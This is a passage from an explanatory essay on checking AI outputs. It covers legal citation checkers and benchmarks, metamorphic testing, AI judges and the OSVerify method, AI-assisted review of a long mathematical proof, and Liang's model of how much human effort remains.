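The checker also raised many false alarms, and only 47.6 percent of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. About a quarter of the citations in the whole data set were wrong, far more than in most real briefs. On those figures, the checker wrongly flags roughly 30 percent of correct citations. If 50 of 1,000 citations in real filings were wrong, it would catch about 41 of them and flag about 280 correct ones, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. A lawyer filing an important brief might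 still accept that, since checking 320 citations takes less time than checking 1,000. The alarms also revealed more than ten typing errors in the original briefs, which people had written before they had such tools.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) took real citations and either replaced the case or changed only the page number, so that the cited page no longer supported the claim. The 14 models tested caught 93 to 100 percent of the wrong cases but, in court opinions, only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages. According to the paper, the models often accepted a citation because the case was about the right topic. More reasoning helped, but GPT-5.4 still missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in opinions. When told to verify the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

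Giving an AI real sources doesn't remove the need for this check. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh 2025) tested commercial research tools that search legal databases before answering, and found that they gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The tools have probably improved since, but a model can still make this kind of error whenever it describes a source in its own words.

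### Recomputing figures and rewording questions

Some errors contradict other parts of the same output. If a report says that sales rose from 250,000 to 275,000 dollars, "an increase of 12 percent", a program can work out that the increase is 10 percent. If a forecast gives three rival candidates a 50, 40 and 20 percent chance of winning, at least one number must be wrong, because they add up to more than 100. Neither check shows which number is wrong, and neither would catch sales figures copied from the wrong year. Comparing each figure with its source can catch errors that these checks miss, as it did in Lijo's experiment, but it would not reveal a misleading choice of figures.

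*Metamorphic testing* compares a program's answers to related questions. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees still knows that it must equal the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that gives different values has a fault. To check an AI, a tester can ask whether a tenant may end a lease early, then ask again in other words or with the names changed, and the answer should stay the same. If the second question is instead whether the landlord can hold the tenant to the lease, the answer should reverse. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

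The method misses errors that the AI repeats when a question is reworded. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It always gets 30 of them wrong, and on another 40 it is as likely to be right as wrong, so a single run contains about 50 errors. If the AI then answers reworded versions, its two answers differ on about 20 of the 40 uncertain questions, and a person can review those. On about 10 of the other 20, both answers are wrong. The roughly 980 answers that pass therefore contain about 40 errors, so the error rate falls only from 5 to 4.1 percent. Rewording may catch more errors if it changes some of the consistently wrong answers, but the errors of accurate models such as GPT-6.2 Astra tend to be consistent.

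A tester must also be sure that the change should not matter. Even replacing "tenant" with "guest" can matter, because a guest can have different legal rights.

### AI judges and OSVerify

A second model can read an output as a whole and decide whether to accept it. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Christian Catalini and two other economists call this a "tempting shortcut" because two systems with the same assumptions can confirm each other's errors. Checks by such systems are not independent, and Kohli found that even a unanimous verdict from several models can be wrong.

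*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026) describes a method called OSVerify, which splits a solution into halves and then quarters. A model looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part, with the full solution still in view. OSVerify then classifies each suspected error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to make the solution invalid. It rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error reaches a chosen threshold.

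The researchers set the threshold so that the method would reject at most a fixed share of correct solutions, such as 5 percent. The table shows how many wrong solutions each method then rejected, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

| Method | Putnam competition problems | Hard2Verify problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 AI verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
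| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected more than 5 percent of the correct solutions, so it was unusable under this limit. Voting helped, but its results levelled off as the researchers added votes.

The benefit is largest when correct solutions are rare. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, and the filter rejects a share $T$ of the wrong ones and $F$ of the correct ones, an expert has to read this many solutions for each correct one found:

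$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-T)}{p\,(1-F)}$$

If 1 solution in 100 is correct, the expert reads 100 solutions for each correct one without a filter. Given the Putnam results and a 5 percent limit, voting reduces that number to 65 and OSVerify reduces it to 32.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same solutions they used to measure the results. When no false rejections were allowed, OSVerify without extra training could not reject any wrong Putnam solutions. Setting a threshold in practice also requires solutions already known to be correct. By the $3/n$ rule, about 60 of them would have to pass to show that the false-rejection rate is below 5 percent, and a new field of research may not have 60. On the other hand, the researchers used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability.

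With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics papers the researchers examined. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. So 12 clean reviews do not establish that a proof is correct, particularly when similar models perform them.

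### AI readers and a 940-page proof

Ravi Vakil released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft a year earlier than planned, and readers reported problems in it within about eight hours. According to Torres, the readers had used different AI models. Their reports show how quickly AI can help people find possible errors in work with no formal version.

A suspected error in a proof is much easier to check than the whole proof, because an expert can go straight to the step in question. The readers therefore did not need a model that was right most of the time. If a model lists 20 suspected errors and 19 are imaginary, the remaining one may still show that the proof fails. But nobody has published how many imaginary errors these readers had to discard, so the case gives no error rate for AI reviewers. It is also unclear from the reports whether Masullo can repair the proof.

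If the models had found no errors, that would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was right. To establish that a 940-page proof is right, somebody has to check every step, either by reading it or by translating it for a proof assistant.

### The Novelty Bottleneck

Better checks would still leave people to decide what they want. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that this sets a limit on how much human work AI can save. The model treats a task as $E$ separate decisions. A share $\nu$ of them is *novel*, meaning that the AI cannot reliably guess what the person would choose. The total human effort is

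$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where $c_v$, $c_c$ and $c_d$ are the effort per decision for checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the task. Automatic checks can bring the checking and correcting costs close to zero, but they don't affect $\nu$. If 10 percent of the decisions are novel, a person has to settle 100 of them in a task with 1,000 decisions and 1,000 in a task ten times larger.

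One such decision is whether the pay function should count paid lunch breaks towards the 40 hours. Liang adds that people often discover what they want only when they see a result. Someone might ask for an app that earns $100,000 a year, then object to one that is barely legal or that will collapse after six months.

The conclusion that effort grows in proportion to the task follows directly from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges. The paper's simulations use the same assumptions, so they aren't separate evidence for it. The argument applies to real work only if its assumptions hold there.

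One instruction, such as "follow the style of the existing code", can settle thousands of decisions, whereas the model assumes that each novel decision needs its own instruction. In mathematics, a theorem can be short to state even if its proof is very long. About 20 lines specified what the 17-million-line Riemann proof had to establish. Alpöge still guided Claude for months, but Torres notes that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Liang accepts that human effort need not grow with the task if the goal is fully specified and a machine can check whether it has been met, but argues that few goals are like this.

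Another assumption is that the AI does not learn during the task. If it did, and its chance of needing help at decision $t$ fell as $\nu = 1/t$, a task with 1,000 decisions would require only about 7.5 instructions, and one with 10,000 about 9.8. Liang considers this the most likely way for the argument to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned this way.

The model also assumes that checking effort grows with the amount of output. Whether it does depends on what the user needs. A reviewer who only wants to show that the error rate is low can check a random sample, which need not be larger for a million outputs than for 10,000. A user who needs every output to be right must have them all checked, so the effort does grow with the amount of output unless a program can do the checking.

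Liang cites a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI on their own projects. The slowdown is consistent with the work involving many novel decisions, but the trial did not measure novelty or how effort grew with task size. It also used tools that are now old. A better test would give people tasks of very different sizes and record time spent on instructions separately from time spent on checking.

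Catalini and colleagues expect checking to be the main limit, because AI lowers the cost of producing work more than the cost of judging it. They also worry about who will do the checking later, since people learn to judge work partly by doing it as juniors. Research they cite found that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16 percent. That doesn't show that reviewers have become worse, but a law firm that gives its first drafts to AI will eventually need senior lawyers who can tell when a real case doesn't support the argument, and it will have to train them another way.
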